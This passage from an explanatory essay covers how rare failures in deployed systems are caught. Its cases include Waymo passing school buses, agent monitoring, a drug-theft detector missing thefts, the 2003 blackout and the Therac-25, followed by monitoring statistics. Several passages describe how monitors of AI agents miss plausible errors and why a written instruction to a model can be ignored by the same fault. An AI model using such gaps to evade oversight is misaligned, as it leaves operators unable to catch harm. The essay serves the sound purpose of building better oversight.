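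On 5 November Waymo wrote to the district that it had updated its software to solve the problem. By 20 November the district had documented 19 cases, five of them after that letter, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In one of the five, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

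Waymo did not agree to this. It had found a software fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on, and installed an update on 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered the update sufficient and believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation. The district recorded another violation on 1 December.

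The regulator, NHTSA, opened its evaluation on 17 October, and on 10 December Waymo notified it of a recall, a software update for 3,067 vehicles. These dates come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency that investigates accidents. The violations continued after the recall. By the middle of January, the district had counted 24, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026), or 23, according to Education Week (2026).

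One of the January cases shows how a second opinion can fail. On 12 January an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus with its red lights flashing. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

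The first fix did not end the violations, but it is hard to tell whether it reduced them. The district documented 14 cases from August to 5 November, five more in the next 15 days, and four or five more in the eight weeks after that, which included school holidays. To tell, we would need to know how often Waymo cars encountered a stopped bus in each period. Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers could be true on average, even though its cars still broke the law. The district's footage can't settle either question, because it records only the cars that passed a stopped bus.

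Waymo may have had little evidence of its own, because a car can pass a school bus without hitting anyone, and an empty car has no passenger to complain. The bus cameras were a good second measurement because they belonged to someone else and worked independently of Waymo's software. But they existed only because human drivers also pass school buses, and no such camera records most errors an AI system can make. Outsiders also need somewhere to report failures. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, two public collections of AI failures, accept reports from anyone.

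The table compares the sources of evidence. The times are rough estimates for a rare failure.

| Evidence | What it can catch | What it misses | Time to detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known-answer tests | Repeatable faults that affect a test case | Faults outside the test set, random errors | A day, or months if the error is random |
| Second measurement | Single wrong outputs | Errors that both methods share | Minutes to days |
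| Disagreement between models (D3M) | A broad decline when the cases change | Rare errors, changes in the correct answer | One batch of cases |
| Random expert audit | Errors nobody had thought of | Errors the record can't show | Months to years |
| Follow-up of outcomes | Harm from outputs that looked right | Harm lost among other causes | Weeks to years |
| User complaints | Errors that users recognise | Plausible errors | Hours to years |
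| Outside observers | Harm to people who don't use the system | Anything out of public view | Weeks to years |

### Watching agents while they act

Most of this evidence arrives after the output has had its effect. That may be tolerable when the output is a draft that someone can correct, but it is more serious when an AI agent pays bills or deletes files itself. The non-profit Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* calls for automated monitors that follow an agent's actions as they happen, and either stop the agent or call in a person when something looks wrong. The paper's contributors include people from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities.

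One report proposes that how closely an agent is monitored should depend on the stakes of its work, whether its actions can be reversed, and its "affordances", meaning what its design allows it to do. An agent that handles financial data or affects someone's health needs closer watching than one that schedules meetings. Payments and sent messages are hard to take back, while an agent in a test environment can do little lasting damage. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in less obvious ways than one that follows a fixed sequence of steps.

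The main argument for matching monitoring to these properties is cost. Monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and an operator who watched every action equally closely would spend most of the money on harmless ones. A badly adjusted monitor also either gives people too many warnings or misses the serious failures. Partnership on AI also recommends layers of checks before an action, during it and across a series of actions. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at AI providers, where fast filters screen each exchange, slower and more thorough classifiers examine what the filters flag, and other monitors later search the logs for patterns.

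A monitor can stop only the failures it recognises. If an agent pays a plausible invoice to the wrong supplier, the payment looks like hundreds of correct ones. A second measurement, such as checking the payment against the supplier's details in a separate register, would help more than watching the agent more closely.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on how long the failure stays hidden. A company can restore an overwritten document from a backup, but not if it keeps backups for 30 days and discovers the error after 83. An operator should therefore count an action as reversible only if someone is likely to find the error in time to undo it.

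### When the monitor fails

Erlanger Baroness, a hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, uses an AI product called Sentri7 to detect drug theft by staff. The software compares the drugs taken from medicine cabinets with the records of what patients received. In March 2025 a nurse anaesthetist there began taking fentanyl left over from operations, once or twice a week at first and daily by June. The software failed for months to flag missing drugs, according to CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it*, which draws on an order by the state's nursing board.

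The nurse's colleagues were the first to notice a problem, reporting around 30 June that he was slurring his speech and swaying on his feet with his eyes closed. He failed a drug test, and the hospital dismissed him. It then audited four months of his records and found about five instances of missing drugs that Sentri7 had not flagged, along with other discrepancies that it should have flagged.

The cause is still unclear. The nursing board wrote that Sentri7 was in an "initial learning phase" at Erlanger. An executive at Wolters Kluwer, which makes Sentri7, said, speaking generally, that the software has no such phase because it trains on nine to twelve months of a new hospital's past data. A drug security pharmacist at Johns Hopkins suggested that such software works less well in operating theatres, where staff record drugs differently, and another specialist wondered whether the hospital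 had used it wrongly. Wolters Kluwer said it remained confident in its software but would not discuss the case, and the hospital declined to comment. The board was investigating the nurse's conduct and did not base its order on a technical examination of Sentri7.

In an earlier study, from 2022, researchers ran the software on two years of data from ten hospitals, which included 22 nurses who were known thieves. It identified all 22, between a week and a year and a half sooner than people had. The study's main author worked for the company that then owned the product. Even if we accept this result, by the 3/n rule the software could still miss about 14% of such thieves. The test also included only thieves whom people had already caught, so it could not show how well the software detects thefts that leave fewer traces.

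Some of the thefts at Erlanger may have left no trace in the records. The nurse was stealing daily by June, so there were probably dozens of thefts, yet the audit found only about five instances of missing drugs and an unspecified number of other discrepancies. If someone keeps leftover fentanyl but records it as thrown away, the records balance, so software that only compares records can't detect the theft.

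While Sentri7 raised no alarm, the hospital could not tell whether nobody was stealing or the software was missing the thefts. Operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, had the same problem on 14 August 2003, the day of a blackout across the north-eastern United States and Ontario. At 14:14 the program that produced alarms in their control room stalled. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the rest of the system went on collecting accurate data, but no alarms appeared, and the operators took this to mean that the grid was in order.

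Several safeguards then failed in turn. At 14:41 the main server broke down and its functions, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Both servers sent automatic messages to the computer staff, who did not tell the control room. The staff restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostic checks confirmed that every expected program was running. The alarm program was running but still frozen, and nobody asked the operators whether alarms were appearing again.

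While the alarms were not working, three major power lines touched trees and shut down, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Neighbouring grid companies and the regional coordinator could see signs of trouble because their systems were still receiving data from FirstEnergy, and they telephoned to report them. When one neighbour reported that a line had briefly tripped, an operator dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant because his own screen showed nothing. The control room told the computer staff about the missing alarms at 15:42, 88 minutes after the alarms had stopped.

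NERC, the industry body responsible for the grid's reliability, objected to blaming the machinery. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), its report, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations. The objection is fair, because the operators could have checked the lines by hand if they had known about the fault, and the company could have arranged for them to know.

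### How to test a monitor

An alarm system can warn people when it stops working, but the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that FirstEnergy's had no such function. In the usual method, the alarm system sends a regular signal, for instance every minute, and a separate device warns someone if the signal stops.

A test signal has to pass through every step that a real alarm would, because a check that only confirms that the program is running can miss the failure, as FirstEnergy's diagnostics did at 15:08. A control room could send an artificial fault through the system every ten minutes, which would appear on the operators' screen as a labelled test. If none appeared for twenty minutes, the operators would know that they could no longer rely on an absence of alarms.

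The same idea works for a monitor that looks for wrong outputs or suspicious records. Somebody plants faults in the data and counts how many the monitor finds. Erlanger could have entered a few fictitious missing vials in its operating theatre records each month. If Sentri7 had missed them, the hospital would have known within weeks that it needed another check there, whatever the reason.

Planted faults also show how much reassurance an absence of alarms should give. Let p be the chance, before looking at the monitor, that someone is stealing drugs, and c the share of planted thefts that the monitor catches. If it raises no false alarms, the chance that someone is stealing after a month without an alarm is

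p(1 − c) ÷ (1 − pc)

Suppose p is 10%. If the monitor catches 90% of planted thefts, a month without an alarm lowers the chance to about 1%. If it catches 20%, the chance is still about 8%, so the hospital has learned very little from that month.

This calculation assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. People tend to plant faults they can imagine, which are also the faults that developers designed the monitor to find. Operators can reduce the problem by copying real failures from other organisations and by having outsiders invent new ones. Whoever plants the faults should keep a list so that they can remove every fault afterwards, and should hide it from the staff who run the monitor. In the drug example, someone also has to make sure that nobody accuses a nurse of a fictitious theft.

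A monitor should also be independent of the system it watches. FirstEnergy's backup server was separate equipment, but it took over the same stalled program. Many of the control room's paper charts depended on the same computers, and when the computers failed, the pens went on drawing a flat line at the last valid value. A few charts received their measurements directly and kept working, but they showed mainly the grid's frequency, which was little help. So an independent monitor also needs to measure something useful. For the dosing assistant, this could mean a program on a different server, from a different supplier, that reads kidney values from the laboratory instead of the patient record.

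The people who check a system have to be independent too. A provider that tests its own monitor has reasons not to look very hard for faults, and hospitals in the United States have no duty to report malfunctions of software like Sentri7. An independent report is useful only if someone is prepared to believe it. A control room could require operators to check the equipment directly before dismissing an outside call that contradicts the screen.

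### Privacy and the inspection of real cases

Audits, complaints and outcome studies all require someone to look at real cases, which may contain medical histories or private conversations. At Anthropic in 2025, privacy rules kept engineers from examining many of the bad answers. Removing names does not fully solve the problem, because attackers can sometimes identify people in supposedly anonymous data, as Sidhu and colleagues note. Identifying people is easier when a failure is rare. If a report describes an error that affected one patient on a particular drug in a small hospital, the staff there may know who it was.

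Removing details can also destroy evidence. For example, a privacy filter might delete the kidney values that an auditor needs to check the dosing assistant.

The conflict is less severe for some kinds of evidence. Known-answer tests and planted faults use invented people, so an operator can run them as often as it likes and share the results with the provider. Automated checks can run inside the hospital and send out only totals, such as the number of doses above the limit. D3M doesn't need the original training data once it is in use, and Nguyen and colleagues give privacy law as one reason for this design. It still must process new patients' data, but it can do so on the hospital's own computers.

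When someone has to read real cases, it often makes sense for the operator's staff to do it. A hospital pharmacist, for example, already has access to patients' records for their care, while the provider's engineers do not. The pharmacist can audit the sample and then send the provider an invented patient record that triggers the same error. This works for repeatable faults but may not for intermittent ones, which can depend on the exact case and the state of the servers at that moment.

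Operators can also ask users for permission to inspect a case, for example when they submit a complaint. Such cases can help find a cause, but they come from people who noticed something wrong, so they can't show how often errors go unnoticed. To estimate that, operators need a random sample that includes people who never complained. Operators can limit the intrusion by keeping the sample small, recording who opens each case and deleting the copies after the audit. But they should not delete the original records too soon, because they may need them to find the people a hidden failure has harmed.

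## How fast can a rare failure be caught, and at what cost in false alarms?

Most of these sources of evidence sometimes produce false alarms. An operator who requires more evidence before each alarm will have fewer false alarms, but real failures will run for longer. The extra delay depends on whether the operator flags single cases, watches an average score, keeps a running count or tests at fixed intervals. Inputs to the calculations are invented for illustration unless a source is named.

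### Most flags are false when failures are rare

When failures are rare, even a monitor with a low false alarm rate can flag more good cases than failures. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good cases, and 1 case in 10,000 is a failure. A million cases then contain 100 failures and 999,900 good cases. The monitor flags 90 of the failures and about 10,000 of the good cases, so only about 1 flag in 112 is a real failure.

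Let p be the failure rate, s the share of failures that the monitor catches (its recall) and f the share of good cases that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are real, called precision, is

precision = p × s ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

When failures are rare (p is small), the false-alarm rate f matters much more than s, the share of failures caught. Catching every failure would add only 10 more real flags, and there would still be 10,000 false ones. For half of the flags to be real with s unchanged, f would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

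A monitor with so many false flags can still be worth having. The hypothetical dosing assistant handles 2,000 cases a day and gets 1 in 5,000 wrong, so this monitor would flag about 20 good doses a day and about one bad dose every three days. At three minutes per flag, a pharmacist would spend about an hour a day checking flags and would find the first bad dose within about three days on average. A pharmacist who checked 20 random cases a day would need 250 days. But only about 1 flag in 56 is real, so the pharmacist may overlook some bad doses because of the prevalence effect, and automatically shutting down the assistant at every flag would make no sense.

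A second check on the flagged cases helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it were equally accurate, it would leave 81 real flags and 100 false ones from the original million cases. Nearly half of the remaining flags would then be real, but the second check would miss nine failures that the first had caught.

OpenAI faces the same problem when it looks for signs of distress among ChatGPT users. It published the following estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025).

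| Signal | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs. All the figures measure what users write, not how often ChatGPT answers badly.

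OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates considerably. The lowest figure, 0.01% of messages, is the same as the 1 in 10,000 in our example. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags 0.01% of the others. It flags 190 messages in a million. If a small adjustment raised the share wrongly flagged to 0.02%, it would flag 290, and the apparent rate would rise by half even though users' behavior had not changed.

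An operator can correct for false flags with

true rate = (share flagged − f) ÷ (s − f)

but only if it knows f very precisely. The monitor in the first example flags 1.009% of all cases. With the correct f of 1%, the formula gives the true rate of 0.01%. If the operator believed that f was 1.01%, the formula would give a rate below zero.

OpenAI accepts some false flags to catch a useful share of real cases. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Human review can't remove all doubt either. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's responses in mental health conversations were desirable, they agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

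In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* still used OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.35 million of 900 million weekly users. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* says OpenAI has since reported that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Multiplying the remaining 1% by the number of users in distress would not give the number of bad answers, because simulated conversations can differ from real ones in difficulty and length.

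### Finding a small drop in an average score

Some faults make answers worse on average without producing any single output that a monitor could flag. The operator can look for these faults by grading a sample of answers and tracking the pass rate. Because the pass rate also varies by chance, detecting a drop half as large takes a sample four times as large.

Suppose that a healthy system passes 80% of graded requests and a fault lowers this by 30 percentage points in the requests it affects. In Anthropic's routing bug of 2025, the affected share was 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour. With 0.8% affected, the overall pass rate falls by only 0.24 points, to 79.76%. With 16% affected, it falls by 4.8 points, to 75.2%. If d is the overall drop as a fraction, the number of graded requests needed is about

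n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ d²

Using 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and using 0.842 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real drop. The product 0.8 × 0.2 measures how much single results vary. When the affected share is 0.8%, d is 0.0024 and the operator needs about 170,000 graded requests. When the share is 20 times as large, at 16%, d is 0.048 and the operator needs only about 430, or 1/400 as many, because the required number falls with the square of d.

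The calculation assumes that requests are independent and that the operator knows the normal pass rate exactly. If the operator has to estimate that rate from an earlier sample of the same size, each sample needs about 340,000 requests in the case with 0.8% affected.

The grader has to stay the same too. Many companies use one language model to grade another's answers. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, had an old and a newer version of a grading model score the same answers. On eight of the nine criteria tested, the newer version's average score was about 2 to 7 points higher out of 100. That is roughly ten to thirty times the 0.24-point drop that the operator in our example is trying to find.

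Li's remedy is to have the current grader regularly re-score a fixed set of human-rated answers. A fault in the product can't affect these old answers, so if their scores move, the grader has changed. With 200 such answers and one re-scoring for every five new items, the method detected the new grader version in 60 of 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 answers and one re-scoring for every 20 new items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Checking the grader therefore takes up a substantial part of the total grading.

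An operator can often find a fault with far fewer graded requests by breaking the results down by server, software version or user group. Suppose requests are spread evenly over 125 servers and one is faulty, so 0.8% of requests are affected. If the pass rate on that server falls from 80% to 50%, fewer than 20 graded requests from it would be enough to show the drop.

But the operator doesn't know which server to check. If it tested all 125 separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a healthy system would produce about six false alarms per round. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% by the number of comparisons, which leaves 0.04% for each server. The operator then needs about 40 graded requests per server, or 5,000 in total, which is still far fewer than 170,000.

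Li found a similar advantage in an experiment where answers became slightly worse on only one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the drop, but one that pooled all the topics with the same grading budget never did, even when the stronger of two grading models scored 30% of the answers.

Splitting the data too finely removes the advantage. Separating every combination of 125 servers, four versions and ten user groups would give the operator 5,000 groups, and at just 50 requests per group it would need 250,000 requests. Sorting one sample three separate ways, by server, by version and by user group, needs fewer requests and takes 139 comparisons. But this can miss a fault that affects only one version on one server, and a fault spread evenly over all servers will not show up in a comparison of servers.

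### Watching continuously

The sample sizes above are for a single test. An operator who repeats the test after every new case gets many chances to be misled by a random dip. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps applying it to an endless stream. Li repeated a standard test with a 5% error limit after every observation in streams where nothing had changed. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from the other.

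The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, is designed for continuous monitoring. The operator keeps a running score that rises with each case more likely under a fault than in normal operation, and falls with each case less likely under a fault. The score can't go below zero, because otherwise a long good period could push it so low that a later fault would go unnoticed. An alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold.

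Suppose 0.5% of cases normally lead to a complaint and a fault would raise this to 1%. A complaint is twice as likely under the fault, so it adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the score. A case without a complaint is slightly less likely under the fault and subtracts about 0.005, so about 138 such cases cancel one complaint. In normal operation, complaints average one per 200 cases, so the score keeps returning to zero. After the fault begins, they average one per 100, so the score rises by an average of 0.00194 per case.

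This average rise is the information per case. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, calls it the Kullback–Leibler divergence and explains that it governs the trade-off between delay and false alarms. The approximate delay is

delay = ln(cases between false alarms) ÷ information per case

If the operator accepts one false alarm per million cases, the delay is 13.8 ÷ 0.00194, or about 7,100 cases. By then there have been about 71 complaints instead of the usual 36. The delay would be about 71 days at a clinic with 100 cases a day and less than two hours at a service with 100,000.

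The clinic takes 27 years to handle a million cases and the large service takes ten days, so the two operators would probably choose different limits. If each accepted one false alarm a year, the delay in catching a failure would be about 54 days at the clinic and a little over two hours at the service.

Because of the logarithm, tolerating more false alarms speeds up detection only a little. If the operator accepted one per 10,000 cases instead of one per million, the delay would fall from 7,100 cases to about 4,700. A stronger signal helps much more. If the fault raised the complaint rate to 5% instead of 1%, the delay would be about 190 cases. Collecting better evidence, for instance by asking users a specific question about the output, will therefore often help more than lowering the threshold.

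The test also depends on the size of the rise it is designed to find. With the scores above, if complaints rose only to 0.7%, the running score would still tend to fall, and an alarm could take a very long time. For the dosing assistant, even if every bad dose led to a complaint, the complaint rate would rise only from 0.5% to 0.52%. A CUSUM designed for that rise would, by the formula, take about 3.5 million cases, or nearly five years, to detect it. That is longer than the million cases between false alarms, so an alarm would be almost no evidence that the assistant was faulty.

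Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no other method can have a much shorter worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare (*Beyond boundaries*, a 2024 review of his work). But an operator who doesn't know exactly how a fault changes the data will do worse than the formula predicts. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured this gap for programs that check a language model's answer token by token to detect when made-up content begins. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those.

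Itkin attributes most of the gap to the detector's score, which used about 22% of the information in the measurements. Even this performance came with one false alarm per 100 tokens. Answers in the test data were about 120 tokens long, so roughly 70% of sound answers would trigger a false alarm if the alarms were independent. This is a preprint by a single researcher about one kind of failure, and the gap may be smaller elsewhere. Still, the 7,100 cases in our example are best read as a minimum.

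### Evidence that stays valid under constant checking

Recent methods let an operator check the results after every case without losing control of false alarms. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes them as measures of evidence that remain valid whenever someone decides to stop and look. Many work like a series of bets. A program starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each case, stakes part of it on the case looking like a fault. The odds are set so that the program gains nothing on average if the system is healthy. If the operator treats reaching 20 units as an alarm, a healthy system has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever triggering it, however often the operator checks.

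Li used this method to watch the grading model. The method raised false alarms in about 3% of streams where nothing had changed, compared with 67 to 75% for repeated standard tests. Making many comparisons still raises the threshold for each alarm. Li's monitor for falls in quality watched five criteria on six topics, with an overall false alarm limit of 10%. Each of the 30 combinations had to reach 300 units to trigger an alarm, whereas a combination monitored alone would have needed 10.

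Controlling false alarms does not guarantee fast detection. Farran's monitor checks whether a model's predicted probabilities match what happens. On a standard benchmark, it detected changes about as often as the strongest competing methods, but it took substantially longer when the change affected only part of the data, as is usual with a rare failure. Many monitors also react to any change, including harmless ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a method that estimates the model's average error and raises an alarm only if that error becomes excessive.

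Most monitors also need someone to decide in advance what to measure. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) developed one that learns what to measure as it runs. Before each new case arrives, a program uses the earlier cases to guess how the data may have changed, and defines a score that should be high if the guess is right. Defining the score in advance prevents the program from fitting it to the new case. The program bets that the new case will score above the average for a reference set of cases from normal operation, and its return is the new case's score minus that average.

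The program also places a new unit with each case, in case the change begins there. While nothing has changed, the total grows by one unit per case on average, so an alarm set at 10,000 units comes after at least 10,000 cases on average. This guarantee is weaker than limiting the chance of ever having a false alarm to 5%, because it allows false alarms to recur. Zhou and colleagues prove the guarantee only in the limit of a very large reference set, but in their experiments a set of 30 cases was enough to control false alarms.

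A test of the method at the University of California, San Francisco, used clinical notes drafted by AI scribes and the doctors' edits to them. The notes came from the 60 days before and after a known model update in the rheumatology department. The monitors that learned what to look for detected the update substantially faster than those with a fixed measure. One version, in which a language model put its guesses into words, found that after the update doctors less often had to restructure the drafts or remove unnecessary content. The rheumatologists also reported that the notes had improved.

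The change detected in this case was an improvement, so somebody still has to check whether a detected change is harmful. The changes in the experiments also affected a much larger share of the texts than a rare failure would. In a test on restaurant reviews, for example, the share that mentioned the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%. An error in 1 of every 500 notes would give the program very few examples to learn from, and the error might look different each time.

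### Tests at fixed intervals

A safeguard that seldom has to act produces no stream of data to watch, so engineers test it on a schedule. The formula from the first section gives the average share of time for which such a safeguard is out of action without anyone knowing, called its unavailability:

unavailability = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

Suppose a safeguard breaks once in ten years on average, or 0.1 times a year. With yearly tests, its unavailability is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.05. With monthly tests, it is about 0.004.

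This assumes that each test finds every fault. Engineers often test emergency shutdown valves by moving them only part of the way, which avoids stopping the plant but can't show that the valve closes fully. If the monthly test can reveal 80% of faults and the others stay hidden for ten years, the unavailability has two parts:

0.8 × 0.1 × (1/12) ÷ 2 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.003 + 0.100 ≈ 0.10

Nearly all of the total comes from faults the test can't detect. Testing every week would hardly change the total, but a complete test every two years would reduce it to about 0.02.

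For the dosing assistant, the safeguard could be the small dose-checking program from the previous section. The assistant produces about 146 bad doses a year. If the program catches every bad dose while it is working, the number it misses depends on how often it isn't working.

| Test schedule | Unavailability | Bad doses missed per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete test every year | 0.05 | 7.3 |
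| Complete test every month | 0.004 | 0.6 |
| Monthly test that can reveal 80% of faults | 0.10 | 15 |
| The same, with a complete test every two years | 0.02 | 3.4 |

The industrial standard IEC 61508 sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, level 1 means an unavailability between 0.01 and 0.1, and each higher level is ten times stricter. Judged by unavailability alone, a safeguard that breaks once in ten years would reach level 1 with complete yearly tests and level 2 with complete monthly tests. With the incomplete monthly test, it would fall just short of level 1.

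The program that checks doses runs all day, however, and for such functions the standard counts dangerous failures per hour. Level 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours, and level 4 fewer than one in 100 million. A program that breaks once in ten years, or about 88,000 hours, just misses level 1, even with monthly tests. To reach any level, a program must also meet separate requirements for systematic faults, such as design errors, which include software bugs.

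The test-interval formula assumes a constant failure rate, as if a fault were equally likely to begin on any day. This is one of several assumptions behind the formula that fail for AI systems. A valve can stick at any time, but software usually starts to fail when somebody changes it, its data or a system connected to it. If a provider updates a model on the first of each month and the operator tests it on the second, a new fault that the test can reveal goes undetected for one day. If the operator tests on the 28th, the fault goes undetected for nearly four weeks. An operator should therefore test after every known change and keep some scheduled tests for unannounced changes.

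The formula also treats each fault as one that a test either always finds or never finds. A stuck valve fails every complete test, but an AI system with a random fault can pass many. If each test has a chance c of revealing the fault, the average time for which it stays hidden is

test interval × (1/c − 1/2)

When c is 1, this is the usual half of the interval between tests. If the fault affects 1 case in 5,000 and each test has 100 cases, c is about 0.02. With monthly tests, the fault would then last about 50 months on average.

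Engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate from thousands of similar valves over many years. AI models change too often for that, so a figure like 0.1 failures a year would be a guess. The formula also assumes that repairs never introduce new faults.

Finally, a second copy of an AI model adds almost no protection as a backup, because both copies contain the same fault from the same day. In contrast, if a plant has two valves that break independently, are tested yearly and are each unavailable 5% of the time, both are unavailable at once only about 0.3% of the time.

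## What limits the harm while nobody knows?

Even a good monitor can take weeks to reveal a rare failure, and some failures never trigger one. A few safeguards, such as a maximum dose or an account that can read files but not delete them, limit the harm from the first bad case, even if nobody ever learns of the fault. Engineers learned the value of such limits from a radiotherapy machine built without some of them.

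### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built machines that treat tumours with beams of electrons or X-rays. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), the early models were older machines with a computer added for convenience, and they kept the hardware interlocks that physically stop the beam if a part is out of place. AECL designed the Therac-25, on sale from late 1982, around the computer and left out several of these interlocks because software could make the same checks. One programmer wrote the software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining why.

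The machine had a turntable that moved different equipment into the beam. For electron treatment, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, the beam was about a hundred times stronger and needed other equipment in its path. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the electron position, the patient would receive a massive overdose.

This happened at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986, after two years and more than 500 patients without a serious accident. A technician typed "x" for X-ray, corrected it to "e" for electron, and quickly confirmed the other entries. One part of the program had already set up the beam from the old entry, while another moved the turntable according to the new one, and nothing checked that the two matched. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose of 6 units out of 202. The technician was used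 to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam came on again. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000. The displayed dose was too low because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors.

He died five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same fault caused a fatal overdose in a second patient at the clinic. In all, six patients received massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, though only eleven machines were in use.

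AECL repeatedly assured clinics that the machine was safe. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It told clinics that its modifications had improved the hazard rate by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a clinic in Yakima, Washington, reported unexplained burns, AECL replied that no malfunction could have caused them. The clinic's physicist later wrote that the staff had not suspected an overdose because of the claimed improvement. In Tyler, an AECL engineer reportedly said that an overdose was impossible, and the clinic put the machine back into service four days before the second accident. By then AECL had not installed an independent device to verify the turntable's position, although a consultant, the Canadian radiation authority and a lawyer for the Hamilton clinic had each asked for one.

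The older Therac-20 also contained the software fault behind the Tyler accidents. At the University of Chicago, students who edited their entries in unusual ways blew fuses on that machine, sometimes three times a week, and a physicist there traced the blown fuses to the fault. Independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so Leveson and Turner call the fault "just a nuisance" on the Therac-20. The two machines differed in other ways too, but accident records rarely provide anything closer to a controlled comparison.

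After a second overdose in Yakima, caused by a different software fault, the FDA insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that stopped the beam after a single pulse if the radiation was too high. An FDA official wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new features would prevent catastrophic consequences.

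### Why a limit should be independent

A limit is useful only if it still works when the system it guards has failed. Let u be the share of time that the limit is out of order for reasons of its own, and s the share of dangerous outputs whose cause also disables the limit. Then

share of dangerous outputs that get through = s + (1 − s) × u

Take 1,000 dangerous outputs and a limit that is out of order 1% of the time. If nothing disables both together, 10 outputs get through. If the cause disables the limit in one case of ten, 109 get through, and even a perfectly maintained limit could not bring that below 100. On the Therac-25, the software that positioned the turntable also checked its position, so s was high. (A limit can also break without anyone noticing, which is why it needs the regular tests described in the previous section.)

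Leveson and Turner recommend treating all the software in a machine as one component and never relying on it alone for safety. An independent limit needs its own source of information, its own way to stop the action, and settings that the guarded system can't change. A separate program on a separate computer can meet these conditions. Mechanical limits are not always independent, because software often controls the hardware backups that remain, as Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective.

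A written instruction to a language model, such as "never delete anything without asking", fails this test. The model has to interpret and follow the instruction, so the fault that makes it act wrongly can also make it ignore the instruction.

### Caps on dose, money and number of actions

The circuit added in 1987 capped the dose, and it worked because the overdoses were about a hundred times too large. A fixed cap would not help with our hypothetical dosing assistant, whose bad doses would be normal for other patients. To catch them, a cap would have to vary with kidney function, like the dose-checking program described earlier.

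Tighter caps catch more errors and also interrupt more good work. If a loose cap sent 1 good dose in 1,000 to a pharmacist for confirmation, the hospital group would have two extra checks a day, or six minutes' work at three minutes each. A tight cap that stopped 1 in 20 would take five hours a day. (All these rates are invented.)

The Therac-25 capped the number of times a technician could resume a paused treatment at five, after which the machine required a full reset. In Hamilton, the technician kept resuming until the machine suspended treatment, and the patient received an estimated 13,000 to 17,000 rads. AECL then reduced the cap to three, although the Canadian authority had asked it to remove the option to resume after dose-rate faults. In Tyler, one or two bursts were enough to kill. A cap on the number of actions therefore helps only if the permitted number can't do serious harm.

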